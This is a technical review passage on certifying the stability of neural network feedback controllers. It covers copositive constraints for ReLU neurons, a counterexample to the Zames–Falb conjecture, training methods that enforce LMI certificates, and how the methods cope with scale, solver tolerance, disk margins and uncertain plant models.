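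### Every quadratic inequality that ReLU satisfies

Vahedi Noori and colleagues use copositive matrices to describe exactly all valid quadratic constraints for ReLU neurons. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive, since 2x₁x₂ cannot be negative when x₁ and x₂ are both nonnegative. It is not positive semidefinite, because x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 gives −2.

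Take n ReLU neurons and a candidate constraint (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) ≥ 0. Choose which inputs are positive and which are negative, and record the signs as ±1 on the diagonal of a matrix D. Let s be the vector of the inputs' magnitudes. Then

v = Ds and w = ½(I + D)s,

because a ReLU passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Both expressions are linear in s, so the constraint becomes sᵀM_D s ≥ 0 for a matrix M_D that we can compute from M and D. The vector s can be any vector without negative entries. M is therefore valid exactly when M_D is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns.

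For one neuron, let M have rows (a, b) and (b, c). A positive input of size s gives (a + 2b + c)s² and a negative one gives as², so M is valid exactly when a ≥ 0 and a + 2b + c ≥ 0. The sector expression w(v − w) has a = 0, b = ½ and c = −1. Both quantities are then zero, so the negative of the expression is also valid, as expected for a function on the boundary of its sector.

With at least two neurons, only two functions satisfy the complete set of constraints. One is the ReLU applied to every input. The other is the flipped ReLU, min(0, v), which no quadratic constraint can exclude because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). The proof that there are no others takes three steps:

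1. Both w(v − w) ≥ 0 and its negative are valid for each neuron, so every output is either zero or equal to its input.
2. For any two neurons, w₁w₂ ≥ 0 is valid, so their outputs can never have opposite signs. Either no neuron ever has a negative output, or none ever has a positive one.
3. For any two neurons, (w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂) ≥ 0 is also valid. Suppose that outputs are never negative, and set v₂ = −1. Then w₂ − v₂ is positive, so w₁ ≥ v₁. Together with the first step, this gives w₁ = max(0, v₁). The other case gives the flipped ReLU in the same way.

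Steps 2 and 3 need a second neuron. For a single neuron, the zero function and the identity also satisfy every constraint.

### Making the complete set computable

Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method for large matrices probably does not exist. The usual substitute is to use a semidefinite program to search for a way to write the matrix as S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive. Every copositive matrix up to size 4 × 4 has this form, but from 5 × 5 onwards some do not. There are still 2ⁿ sign patterns, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues accept that this limits the full set to small n.

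They also offer a smaller set that needs only one copositive matrix. It combines the equation w(v − w) = 0 for each neuron with products of the nonnegative quantities w and w − v. The static inequalities for identical slope-restricted neurons already follow from this set, so adding them changes nothing.

In a loop with four ReLUs and an adjustable feedback strength α, the test proves stability up to an α of about 0.699 with the smaller set and about 1.10 with the complete set. The computing times were similar, at 17.5 and 22.1 seconds for 20 values of α.

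The three-step proof uses only constraints from the smaller set, so both sets allow the same two functions. The gap between 0.699 and 1.10 therefore cannot come from the class of functions. Some of it may come from the S + N substitute, which is not exact for the smaller set's 8 × 8 matrix. The rest comes from the S-procedure.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive a similar complete set of 4ⁿ conditions for differences between two runs of a network. For a network with three hidden neurons, LipSDP's bound on the Lipschitz constant was 1.2528 and the new bound was 1.1817. The largest ratio of output difference to input difference they found among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is essentially exact. Computing it took 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for LipSDP.

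All the constraints in the non-incremental set assume that a ReLU's kink is at the equilibrium. They therefore suit networks without biases.

### ReLU constraints over time

A ReLU at several time steps satisfies the same inequalities as several ReLUs at one time step. For any steps j and k,

w(j)w(k) ≥ 0, w(j)(w(k) − v(k)) ≥ 0 and (w(j) − v(j))(w(k) − v(k)) ≥ 0,

because each is a product of two nonnegative numbers. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, from November 2025, turns these inequalities into hard IQCs for a single ReLU. They include all the Zames–Falb constraints for functions with slopes in [0, 1].

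The example in that paper is the loop

y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + 2w(k) + 0.92w(k−1), with w(k) = φ(−αy(k)).

The aim is to prove stability for the largest possible α. The table gives results for different horizons N. With a longer horizon, the constraints can relate more time steps to one another.

| Horizon N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames–Falb, any φ with slopes in [0, 1] | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
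| Dynamic ReLU constraints | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |

The first row could not reach α = 1.087, because φ(v) = v also has slope 1 and makes the loop unstable from that value. A ReLU, however, keeps this loop stable for every α, so the true limit is infinite. Its output is never negative, so it can only push y upwards. While y is negative, each step at least halves its magnitude or makes it nonnegative. Once y is nonnegative, the neuron outputs zero from then on, and y halves at every step after at most one last push from w(k−1). Almost all the conservatism of the Zames–Falb test here therefore comes from replacing the ReLU with a larger class of functions.

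Vahedi Noori and colleagues had already certified α up to 181.5 for this loop in the 2024 paper that lets V rise between checks. They used static ReLU constraints over 12 steps, and the whole search took about five seconds. They also cite a Zames–Falb limit of 1.087 from earlier work, compared with 0.911 in the table. The earlier figure may be higher because it assumes odd functions, for which *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) allows mⱼ of either sign. A ReLU is not odd, so this allowance does not apply to it.

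In March 2026 the same group, Vahedi Noori and colleagues, extended the dynamic constraints to layers of ReLUs and tested them on a loop with two neurons. They computed an upper bound on the gain, the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance, rather than a stability limit. At N = 3 the ReLU constraints gave a bound of 1.136 and the Zames–Falb constraints gave 1.698. Increasing N cannot make the optimal bound worse, because the solver can set the additional multipliers to zero.

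The ReLU bound of 1.136 is at most 14% too high, because the true gain is at least 1. In this loop, a unit pulse in the first disturbance switches on the first neuron for one step, and the gain is measured at that neuron's output. The feedback then makes both neurons' inputs negative, so they stay off and the output is a single pulse of the same size as the disturbance.

### Where the Zames–Falb test stops

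ReLU constraints outperform Zames–Falb multipliers because they describe a smaller class of functions. Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that, in discrete time, Zames–Falb multipliers are still the best possible test for the class they were designed for. This would mean that a suitable multiplier exists whenever a loop is stable for every function with slopes in a given range, with one bound on the loop's gain that holds for all of them. Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* that this conjecture motivated the search that led to the two-state counterexamples in the first section.

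Su and colleagues divide a possible proof into three steps. The first is to describe nondecreasing functions exactly, using quadratic constraints that compare every two time steps. This works because a nondecreasing function can produce a given input and output signal, up to arbitrarily small errors, if and only if the inputs and outputs are in the same order. The second step is a lossless S-procedure, which would show that the loop can become unstable whenever no multiplier exists. The third is to replace multipliers that change over time with constant ones.

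They completed the first and third steps. The second failed because signals over infinite time require infinitely many comparisons, while the available S-procedure handles only finitely many. They did prove necessity for an enlarged class of relations. Similarly, Jin and Lavaei's test is exact for a surrogate loop but not for the real one.

In July 2026 Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails*, disproved the conjecture. The counterexample is the loop

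y(k+1) = −1.8y(k) − 0.9y(k−1) + 1.1φ(y(k)) + 0.6φ(y(k−1)),

where φ(0) = 0 and the slopes of φ lie in [0, κ]. These are the known limits on κ:

| | κ |
|---|---|
| Largest value that Zames–Falb multipliers can certify | 1.8408 |
| Largest value that Kharitenko's test certifies | 2.1466 |
| Some admissible φ destabilises the loop from | 2.1471 |
| A constant gain of κ destabilises the loop from | 2.176 |

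The Zames–Falb test therefore misses about 14% of the stable range, while the new test comes within 0.03% of the true limit. A numerical solver computed the new limit and could have introduced rounding errors, so Kharitenko also gives an exact certificate in fractions for κ = 2, which is already enough to disprove the conjecture.

The new test uses the same idea as the complete set for ReLU. After a change of variables, φ is any nondecreasing function with φ(0) = 0. Its inputs at N time steps, together with zero, can be in any of (N + 1)! orders, and its outputs must be in the same order. For each order, the gaps between neighbouring values are nonnegative numbers that determine all the inputs and outputs. A quadratic constraint is therefore valid exactly when its matrix, written in terms of these gaps, is copositive for every order. Zames–Falb multipliers use only products of an input and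 an output, but the new constraints can also use products of two inputs or two outputs.

The starting point was a small example from the language model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. For two inputs x = (x₀, x₁) and two outputs y = (y₀, y₁), it is the constraint

|x|² + |y|² + 2yᵀBx ≥ 0, where B has rows (¾, 1) and (−2, ¾).

If the outputs are in the same order as the inputs, yᵀBx is never below −|x||y|, so the left side is at least (|x| − |y|)². If the order is reversed, the left side can be negative. For example, it is −2 when x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1).

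The constraint does not follow from a Zames–Falb constraint. If it did, subtracting some doubly hyperdominant matrix H from B would leave a matrix that never lengthens a vector. The top right entry of B is 1, and subtracting H cannot lower it, so it must stay at 1 and the entry below it must become 0. The bottom right entry of H is therefore ¾. Since H's second row has a nonnegative sum, its bottom left entry is at least −¾. Subtracting it raises the −2 in B to at most −1.25, so the resulting matrix still lengthens some vectors.

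The new test certifies κ up to 2.0784 with N = 4 and up to 2.1466 with N = 5. The Zames–Falb constraints give 1.7046 and 1.7336 at the same horizons. Their limit of 1.8408 applies to multipliers of any length, so a longer horizon would not raise it. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020) derives theoretical limits on how far these multipliers can shift the phase of a sine wave, and finds these limits stricter in discrete time than in continuous time.

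Kharitenko's result applies to discrete-time loops with one memoryless scalar function that passes through the origin and has slopes in [0, κ]. It does not cover continuous time or settle the case in which φ is known to be odd, like tanh, and the mⱼ may have either sign. The new test also needs rapidly more computation as N grows, since N = 5 already involves 720 orders. For 64 identical neurons at a single time step, it would involve 65! orders, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰.

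## Can a policy be trained so that it passes the test?

The tests so far apply to a policy that has already been trained. Ordinary training doesn't account for these tests, so a policy that performs very well may still fail. Several methods therefore include the matrix inequality in training. Some keep the policy inside the set that the test can certify, so an engineer can stop training at any point and have a valid proof. Others only make a certificate likely, so the engineer still has to run the test on the final weights.

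### Which unknowns multiply

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the one-neuron loop, but let training choose both weights of the policy π(x) = W₂ tanh(W₁x). With V = px² and the sector [α, 1], the matrix that must be negative definite has rows

(0.44p − 2αλW₁², 1.2pW₂ + (1 + α)λW₁) and

(1.2pW₂ + (1 + α)λW₁, pW₂² − 2λ).

The Lyapunov unknown p multiplies the output weight W₂, and the multiplier λ multiplies the input weight W₁. The slope α also depends on W₁, because a larger weight widens the range of the neuron's input. In the matrix that Vu and colleagues write out for deeper networks, P likewise multiplies the last layer's weights, and the neurons' multipliers multiply the weights of all the earlier layers.

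The test is the familiar LMI when the weights are fixed, but if the weights are also unknown, its solutions may not form a convex set. For example, the weights (1, −0.8) and (−1, 0.8) give the same policy, −0.8 tanh(x), which the S-procedure certified for |x| ≤ 1. Their midpoint, (0, 0), applies no control, and the loop diverges. A solver can therefore get stuck without finding a certified policy even when one exists.

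Jin and Lavaei's certificate avoids these products because training only has to keep the policy within a Lipschitz bound. The methods below keep the weights in the inequality.

### A change of variables

A linear policy u = Kx has a milder version of the problem, since P multiplies K. The standard remedy is to solve for Y = P⁻¹ and L = KY instead. Multiplying the stability condition by Y on both sides and applying the Schur complement leads to the requirement that the matrix with block rows

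(Y, (AY + BL)ᵀ) and (AY + BL, Y)

be positive definite. This is linear in Y and L, and any solution gives back K = LY⁻¹.

Shah and Cortés use a substitution of this type for plants that contain neural networks. The networks' weights are fixed and only the controller's gains are unknown, so one semidefinite program finds the controller without training. Their example has four states, two inputs and two ReLU networks with two layers of 10 neurons. They report a trace of 0.1959 for the certified ellipsoid, but this must be wrong, because the ellipsoid has to fit inside a ball of radius 0.08, which limits the trace to 0.0256.

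The substitution extends to a policy that adds neurons to a linear part, u = Kx + W₂φ(W₁x), if the neurons' sector is [0, 1]. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and define N = ΛW₁Y. The policy passes the test when the matrix with block rows

(−Y, Nᵀ, (AY + BL)ᵀ),

(N, −2Λ, (BW₂)ᵀ) and

(AY + BL, BW₂, −Y)

is negative definite. No unknown multiplies another, so this is an LMI in Y, L, N, Λ and W₂. For the plant above, Y = 1, L = −0.8, N = 0.5, Λ = 1 and W₂ = −0.5 satisfy it. Translating back gives W₁ = 0.5 and the certified policy u = −0.8x − 0.5 tanh(0.5x).

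The sector's lower bound α must be zero because a positive α brings back the term −2αλW₁², which the substitution cannot make linear. But a sector with α = 0 includes the case where the neurons always output zero, so the linear part K must stabilise the plant on its own, and training can only shape what the neurons add to it.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, work out the substitution for a much broader setting. Their controller receives only a measurement of the state and has its own memory, and the plant may contain an uncertain block that satisfies a hard IQC. They require a dissipation inequality, under which V can rise by no more than the total over time of s, a chosen function of the disturbance d and an output e. Choosing s = 0 gives stability, and choosing s = γ²|d|² − |e|² keeps the gain from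 d to e at or below γ.

The new variables combine blocks of P and P⁻¹ with the controller's matrices, as Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali did for linear controllers in 1997. Junnarkar and colleagues prove that, for a fixed description of the plant's uncertainty, the LMI in these variables has a solution exactly when some controller with as many memory states as the plant satisfies the original inequality with positive definite P and Λ.

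### Projection after each training step

The LMI describes which controllers pass, but the engineer also wants one that earns a high reward. Junnarkar and colleagues alternate between the two goals:

1. Take one step of reinforcement learning, which changes the controller's weights.
2. With these weights fixed, search for a P and Λ that certify them. If the search succeeds, keep the weights and return to step 1.
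3. Otherwise, translate the weights into the new variables using the last valid P and Λ, and find the nearest point that satisfies the LMI.
4. Read off P and Λ from that point and hold them fixed. Then find the certified weights nearest to the ones that reinforcement learning proposed.

Step 3 alone would give a certified controller, but a point that is close in the new variables can be far away in the weights, so step 4 measures the distance again in the weights. Junnarkar and colleagues found that training this way gave more consistent results than training in the new variables directly, with fewer sudden drops in reward. In step 3 they accept a point slightly farther away than the nearest one, for example by 10%, because translating the nearest one back can be numerically unstable.

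They first tested the method on a simulated pendulum with the same mass and length as in Yin and colleagues' experiment. The controller measured only the angle and had two memory states and 16 tanh neurons. Training penalised only the controller's torque. The trained controller's torque penalty was a tenth of that of a linear controller with the same guarantee, but it took longer to bring the pendulum upright.

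Two networks trained without the constraint reached almost zero cost by applying no torque and letting the pendulum fall, which the reward did not penalise. The comparison with them is therefore weak evidence of how much requiring the certificate reduces performance.

The proof for the pendulum places sin θ in the sector [0, 1], which is correct only within 180 degrees of upright, and the algorithm has no condition that keeps the angle in this range. The certificate therefore covers only initial states in a level set of V that fits inside this range. With s = 0 and a non-strict inequality, V never rises, but this alone does not prove that the state converges. The proof also assumes continuous time, but the simulated controller acts every 0.01 seconds.

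The second plant, a cart carrying a flexible metal rod, had four states. The design model treated the rod as rigid, which left two states, and covered the difference with an uncertain block of gain at most 0.1. The certificate limits how strongly a disturbance in the applied force can affect the cart's position and speed. A controller with 16 neurons earned a much higher reward than the linear controller with the same guarantee, and nearly as high a reward as the same network trained without the constraint. The unconstrained network again failed to stabilise the plant, because the reward strongly favoured small forces.

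Adding neurons did not help on the pendulum. The average cost, as a fraction of the maximum possible, was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. Projecting every 20 steps instead of every step raised the cost from 0.02 to 0.23. The standard settings appear three times in these tests, with costs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise, but the increases to 0.23 and 0.27 are too large to be noise.

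### Fewer projections, or none

Work on training policies to pass the test goes back at least to *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020), which trains a policy to copy an expert subject to convex stability and safety conditions. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, which switches between improving the policy and restoring the conditions until the improved policy also satisfies them.

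The main drawback of projection is the computation needed to solve its semidefinite programs. When neurons greatly outnumber states, the work in steps 3 and 4 grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, so doubling that number multiplies the work by about 64. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) therefore uses a first training stage that takes little computation and projects only in a second stage. The paper mainly covers networks that estimate a plant's state from measurements, but an appendix extends the method to recurrent controllers.

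*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) builds the projection into the network as a layer. The network produces controllers and certificates for a family of linear systems with disturbances, and the layer moves each output towards a point that satisfies the LMI. On systems unlike those in training, its outputs satisfied the LMI substantially more often than those of networks trained with a penalty. They prove that the layer's iterations converge to a valid point, but an output after finitely many iterations may not satisfy the LMI, so it still needs to be checked.

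Projection is unnecessary if a formula produces only matrices that satisfy the LMI. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) gives such a formula for networks with internal dynamics. The formula covers every weight matrix that meets a certain contraction condition, which makes any two trajectories of the network approach each other. It writes each matrix in terms of a vector d, an invertible matrix V and a matrix S that never lengthens a vector, and training can adjust these parameters almost freely. But the condition concerns only the network, so it does not by itself prove that a loop with a plant is stable.

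### Penalties on violation

Junnarkar and colleagues also tried a penalty, which takes less computation than a projection. They added a term to the training loss that is zero when the matrix inequality holds and otherwise proportional to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Gradient descent then adjusts P and the multipliers along with the weights, without solving semidefinite programs.

On the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well as projection, and training was steadier in its later stages. On the cart, when the penalty was large enough for all three training runs to pass the final check, the policy stayed close to its linear starting point and earned about a quarter of the reward that projection achieved. Smaller penalties gave higher rewards, but the resulting policies failed the check.

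Vu and colleagues, in September 2026, use a logarithmic barrier instead. If m is the largest eigenvalue of the stability matrix, the loss includes −log(−m), which goes to infinity as m rises towards zero. The policy has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and learns to steer a small car by imitating model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans several steps ahead and applies only the first action of each plan. Their full procedure is:

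1. Collect examples from the expert and start from a certified policy.
2. Let the certified policy drive, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state that the car visits.
3. Add these answers to the data and retrain. The loss counts both the difference from the expert's action and the extra future cost that the policy's action causes, even if the expert plans all later actions.
4. If the new policy fails the test, project it back or continue training with the barrier until it passes.

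The projection in step 4 is weaker than the one Junnarkar and colleagues use. It has no change of variables, so P and Λ still multiply the weights, and a solver may not find a certified policy. The guarantee applies only if the solver finds one.

On the track, the certificate did not reduce tracking accuracy. The root-mean-square distance from the path was 4.15 cm for the expert and 5.65 cm for plain imitation. Training with the barrier and the future-cost term gave 4.30 cm, and another round of data collection reduced this to 3.88 cm. During data collection, the expert also acted as a safety supervisor and could intervene.

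The experiment gives little evidence that the barrier was needed, because the policy from plain imitation also passed the reported test. Vu and colleagues point out that the barrier policies had larger margins, with −m rising from 0.0214 for plain imitation to 0.0362 for the best policy. But multiplying P and Λ by ten makes this margin ten times larger without changing the policy. The loss as written does not fix their scale, so training can lower the barrier term without making the loop safer.

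The certificate is also for a different policy from the one on the car. It assumes a network whose inputs are the vehicle model's four state variables. The deployed network has eight inputs. Only two of them are among those four, and the others include the curvature of the road ahead and the previous steering command. Even for the four-input policy, the condition as printed cannot hold for this vehicle, as an earlier section explained.

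### Train, certify, retrain

The July 2026 paper *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* leaves the proof until after training. An implicit network computes its action from a hidden vector η that appears on both sides of an equation:

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d.

Here y is the measurement, V is a weight matrix, and b and d are biases. A feed-forward network is the special case where W connects each layer only to the next, as in the stacked form used throughout this analysis. A general W allows loops among the neurons.

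With loops, the equation may not have exactly one solution. The equation η = max(0, 0.5η + y) has exactly one for every y, such as η = 2 for y = 1. If we replace 0.5 with 2, there is no solution for y = 1, while for y = −1 both η = 0 and η = 1 work. The paper proves that there is always exactly one solution if the magnitudes of the entries in each row of W add up to less than 1 and the activations have slopes of magnitude at most 1. This condition on W is convex and easy to restore after every training step.

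The rest of the procedure has no such guarantee:

1. Train the controller in simulation, shrinking the rows of W whenever they violate the condition.
2. Fix the weights and solve the LMI for P and Λ.
3. If it has no solution, retrain with a penalty on the violation, tighten the limit on W, change the architecture or start again from a certified linear controller.
4. Accept the controller only once it passes the LMI or a separate check over a bounded region of states.

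Any controller accepted in this way has a valid proof, whatever optimiser produced it. But the loop may never produce an acceptable controller, so the paper calls the procedure a heuristic.

Its one LMI-certified example involved no training. The plant is again x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and the controller has two neurons that feed back into each other. The LMI proves that the total discounted cost from starting state x is at most 1.3006x², about 21% above the exact cost of 1.0744x². The proof works because the neurons are leaky ReLUs with slope 0.5 below zero, which puts them in the sector [0.5, 1]. With ordinary ReLUs, the sector would include zero output, and the test would fail because this controller has no linear part.

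The paper also shows that a nonlinear policy can outperform linear controllers when the actuator has a hard limit. Let x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1, and let the starting state be drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. A linear controller that respects the limit for all these states cannot have a first-step gain above 1 in magnitude. The policy −sat(1.5x), which two ReLU neurons can compute, uses a gain of magnitude 1.5 near zero and clips the action farther out. Its expected sum of squared states is about 0.361, while no such linear controller, even one with memory, can go below 0.417.

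In an example with two states, a similar clipped policy had a cost of 1.36, averaged over 200,000 simulated starts, while the best linear gain that a dense search found had a cost of 3.35. The clipped policy is given here without a certificate.

### Adversarial training

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, from April 2026, uses quadratic constraints for the uncertain part of the plant and the α,β-CROWN verifier for everything else, so V no longer has to be quadratic. V is xᵀPx times a positive factor that a second neural network computes. The state must never leave a level set of V, and within that set V must rise by no more than the dissipation inequality allows.

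1. Start from a controller and a quadratic V designed with LMIs, and choose a box of states.
2. Sample points in the box, then follow gradients to the points where the conditions fail most badly.
3. Adjust the controller, V and the multiplier to reduce these violations, with an extra term that favours a larger level set.
4. When the search has found no violation for many rounds, simulate from a wider box and extend the region to include the runs that converge. Repeat until it stops growing.
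5. Fix everything and use α,β-CROWN to find the largest level set on which it can prove both conditions.

The guarantee comes entirely from step 5, since the search in the earlier steps can miss violations.

The test plant was a pendulum whose motor can produce only slightly more torque than it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller had two memory states and eight ReLU neurons. One experiment certified a limit on the effect of torque disturbances, and the other certified stability under torque errors of up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed, and the total computing time in minutes.

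| | Disturbance limit: area | Time | Uncertain torque: area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Same controller and V, checked with α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| V trained, controller fixed | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The paper highlights a region 78 times larger than the LMI's. Most of that increase comes from changing the verifier, which enlarges the region 51 times with the same controller and the same V. Training then enlarges it by a further factor of 1.52.

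Even the factor of 51 probably overstates how much the quadratic constraints lose, because the LMI baseline searched only for the multipliers and the size of the level set. It kept P fixed, using the P from a design that ignored the torque limit. A search that also chose P, as in Yin and colleagues' method, might have certified a larger region.

The verifier's guarantee has two small gaps. It excludes points very close to the equilibrium, where the strict inequalities being checked cannot hold. It also relies on random sampling, plus a small margin, to find a box meant to contain the level set, so part of the set could lie outside the box. In the disturbance experiment, the final check reduced the region only slightly. The gradient search found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and α,β-CROWN could prove the conditions on 12.5 of it.

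## How large a network and how uncertain a plant can the method handle?

Most of the policies described so far have 64 neurons or fewer and control plants with two to four states. Computing time limits the size of the network. The quality of the plant model also limits the method, because a certificate covers only plants that satisfy its assumptions.

### How the cost grows

With static constraints, a network of N neurons and a plant of n states give one matrix inequality of size n + N. The unknowns are the N multipliers and the n(n + 1)/2 free entries of P. For K unknowns and a matrix of size s, each iteration of a standard interior-point solver takes roughly Ks³ + K²s² + K³ operations. K and s both grow in proportion to N, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the operations per iteration by about 16.

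Constraints with memory take more computation because they enlarge P. K then grows like N², so doubling N multiplies the work by about 64. With 512 neurons and one stored number per neuron, P has more than 131,000 free entries, and the K × K matrix that the solver must factorise would fill about 138 gigabytes.

Wang and colleagues certify a spacecraft policy with 512 neurons using static constraints, which is unusually large for a recent certificate that keeps every weight in the SDP. Vu and colleagues' vehicle policy has 64 neurons. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues derive a reduced inequality whose size depends only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers. A network with ten layers of 256 neurons then needs a matrix no larger than a two-layer network of the same width would, rather than a matrix with 2,560 rows for the neurons. As described earlier, using the reduced inequality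 weakened the spacecraft's certificate only slightly.

Certification happens before deployment, so a run of several hours may be acceptable. But a policy that reads camera images can have a million activations, and a dense matrix with a row and a column for each one takes eight terabytes to store.

### When a solver's answer counts as proof

Solvers use floating-point arithmetic and stop once the remaining violation falls below a tolerance, so they can return an apparent certificate for a false claim. Suppose the neuron in the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x) has the sector [0.2499999, 1]. At the lowest gain, each step multiplies the state by 1.00000008, so the sector includes an unstable loop. With V = x² and the best multiplier, about 1.067, the largest eigenvalue of the test matrix is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept this false certificate.

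One safeguard is to build a margin into the matrix inequality, as Yin and colleagues do. Montazeri and Siami also include one. If the matrix is at most −ε times the identity, numerical errors smaller than ε cannot make it indefinite, so ε must exceed the solver's error.

It is safer to round P and the multipliers to fractions and then test the matrix in exact arithmetic. For |x| ≤ 1 in the same loop, the sector's lower slope is tanh(1), which is irrational. Rounding it down to 0.76 only widens the sector, so the proof stays valid. With V = x² and λ = 0.6, the matrix has rows (−0.472, 0.096) and (0.096, −0.56). Its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant is exactly 0.255104, so it is negative definite, which proves the claim. Larger matrices need an exact factorisation, and the intervals for neurons in deeper layers need to be rounded outwards.

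Learned certificates need such a check even more because, as Tang and colleagues point out, they often violate the matrix inequalities that a guarantee requires.

### Errors in gain and phase

US aviation regulators express robustness requirements as gain and phase margins. A gain margin is the factor by which the control action can be too strong or too weak before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin is the phase shift the loop can tolerate before the same happens. A loop can have large values of both and still fail when a tiny gain error and a tiny phase error occur together. A disk margin accounts for simultaneous gain and phase errors.

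Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, certify disk margins for neural controllers. In the symmetric case, they multiply the action at each frequency by a complex factor

(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α.

For α = 0.353, this covers any gain between 0.70 and 1.43, any phase shift of up to 20 degrees, and some combinations of the two. In the time domain, δ becomes a block whose output has at most α² times the energy of its input. This bound is a hard IQC, so it enters the stability LMI alongside the neurons' sector constraints, with one extra multiplier per action. The block may also be nonlinear or vary over time.

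Such errors can shrink the certified region. If the actuator in the one-neuron loop delivers only 70% of the commanded action, the region of attraction shrinks from ±3.997 to about ±2.78.

Junnarkar and colleagues trained a controller with 16 tanh neurons for a flexible rod on a cart, projecting it after each training step as in their work on dissipativity. It earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a maximum of 4,000. A linear controller with the same guaranteed margin earned about 1,500, and two networks without any guarantee earned about 3,000.

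However, they computed the margin for a simpler plant with a rigid rod, and it does not extend to the flexible rod in the simulation. With the usual stiffness of steel and the paper's other parameters, the flexible rod resonates near 244 radians per second. At that frequency, the plant responds about 32 times as strongly as the rigid model, far beyond the factor of 1.43 that the disk allows.

### Plant matrices known only to intervals

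An engineer may instead know a range for each entry of the plant matrices A and B. Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, adapt the region-of-attraction test of Yin and colleagues to this case. The original inequality contains AᵀPA, which is quadratic in A. A Schur complement turns the inequality into an equivalent one that is linear in A and B. If the new inequality holds with the same P and λ at every corner of the ranges, it holds for every plant within them, because each such plant is a weighted average of the corners.

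The number of corners can reach 2^(n(n + m)) for n states and m actions, which is 64 for two states and one action but about 8 × 10²⁸ for eight states and four actions. Checking an uncertain LMI over all the ranges is NP-hard in general. Zhang and Xu therefore replace the corners with a single, stricter inequality. It uses a matrix version of 2ab ≤ γa² + b²/γ to bound the effect of each uncertain entry, and the solver chooses the weights. They give three forms of this inequality and prove that either all three are feasible or none is, so one can use the smallest.

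The method was tested on a row of one to four carts joined by springs and dampers, whose stiffness and damping could each be off by 5%. The controllers had two layers of 8 neurons for one or two carts and two layers of 16 for three or four.

| Carts | States | Time, smallest inequality | Time, all corners | Certified volume, smallest inequality | Certified volume, all corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
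| 1 | 2 | 0.098 s | 0.103 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.142 s | 2.153 s | 288.2 | 288.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.169 s | 673.4 s | 2,036 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.320 s | over 3 hours | 22,473 | – |

The shortcut lost less than 1% of the volume wherever both methods finished. The intervals may lose more volume because they treat the entries as independent. In Zhang and Xu's other example, a pendulum between 0.49 and 0.51 metres long, a shorter pendulum both falls faster and responds more strongly to the motor. The intervals include plants that no single length can produce, such as one that falls like the shortest pendulum but responds to the motor like the longest.

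The same V has to decrease for every admissible plant, so the certificate also covers a plant whose parameters drift within their ranges during operation. This is useful for worn tyres or changing loads, but the test is stricter than necessary when the parameters are unknown and constant.

### A recorded trajectory instead of a model

In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (June 2026), Zhang, Coulson and Xu use a recording of states and actions instead of plant matrices. They assume that the plant is linear and that the policy is known.

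The method relies on linearity. Suppose we know only that a plant with one state moved from 1 to 1.2 under action 0, and then from 1.2 to 0.44 under action −1. To predict what happens at state 1 under action −0.6, we write this pair as a combination of the recorded ones:

(1, −0.6) = 0.28 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1.2, −1).

The next state is the same combination of the recorded next states, 0.28 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues use this to write the change in V directly in terms of the data. With noiseless data, the resulting LMI is equivalent to the usual one and has the same size.

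This requires n + m recorded steps with linearly independent state–action pairs, which ordinary operation may not supply. If the policy is linear, u = Kx, the actions add no information beyond the states, and the condition fails however long the recording is. A neural policy that is nearly linear around its equilibrium barely meets the condition, so small measurement errors can leave the plant very uncertain. Deliberately chosen actions in a separate experiment would avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues leave weaker conditions on closed-loop data to future work.

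When the recording is noisy, many plants could have produced it. Zhang and colleagues assume a bound on the noise energy and use the S-procedure with one more multiplier to cover every plant consistent with the recording. They tested the noise-free and noisy versions on a simulated linear pendulum with the 64-neuron policy of Yin and colleagues. Three recorded steps were enough. Noise reduced the certified area by about 20%, from 1.76 to 1.42.

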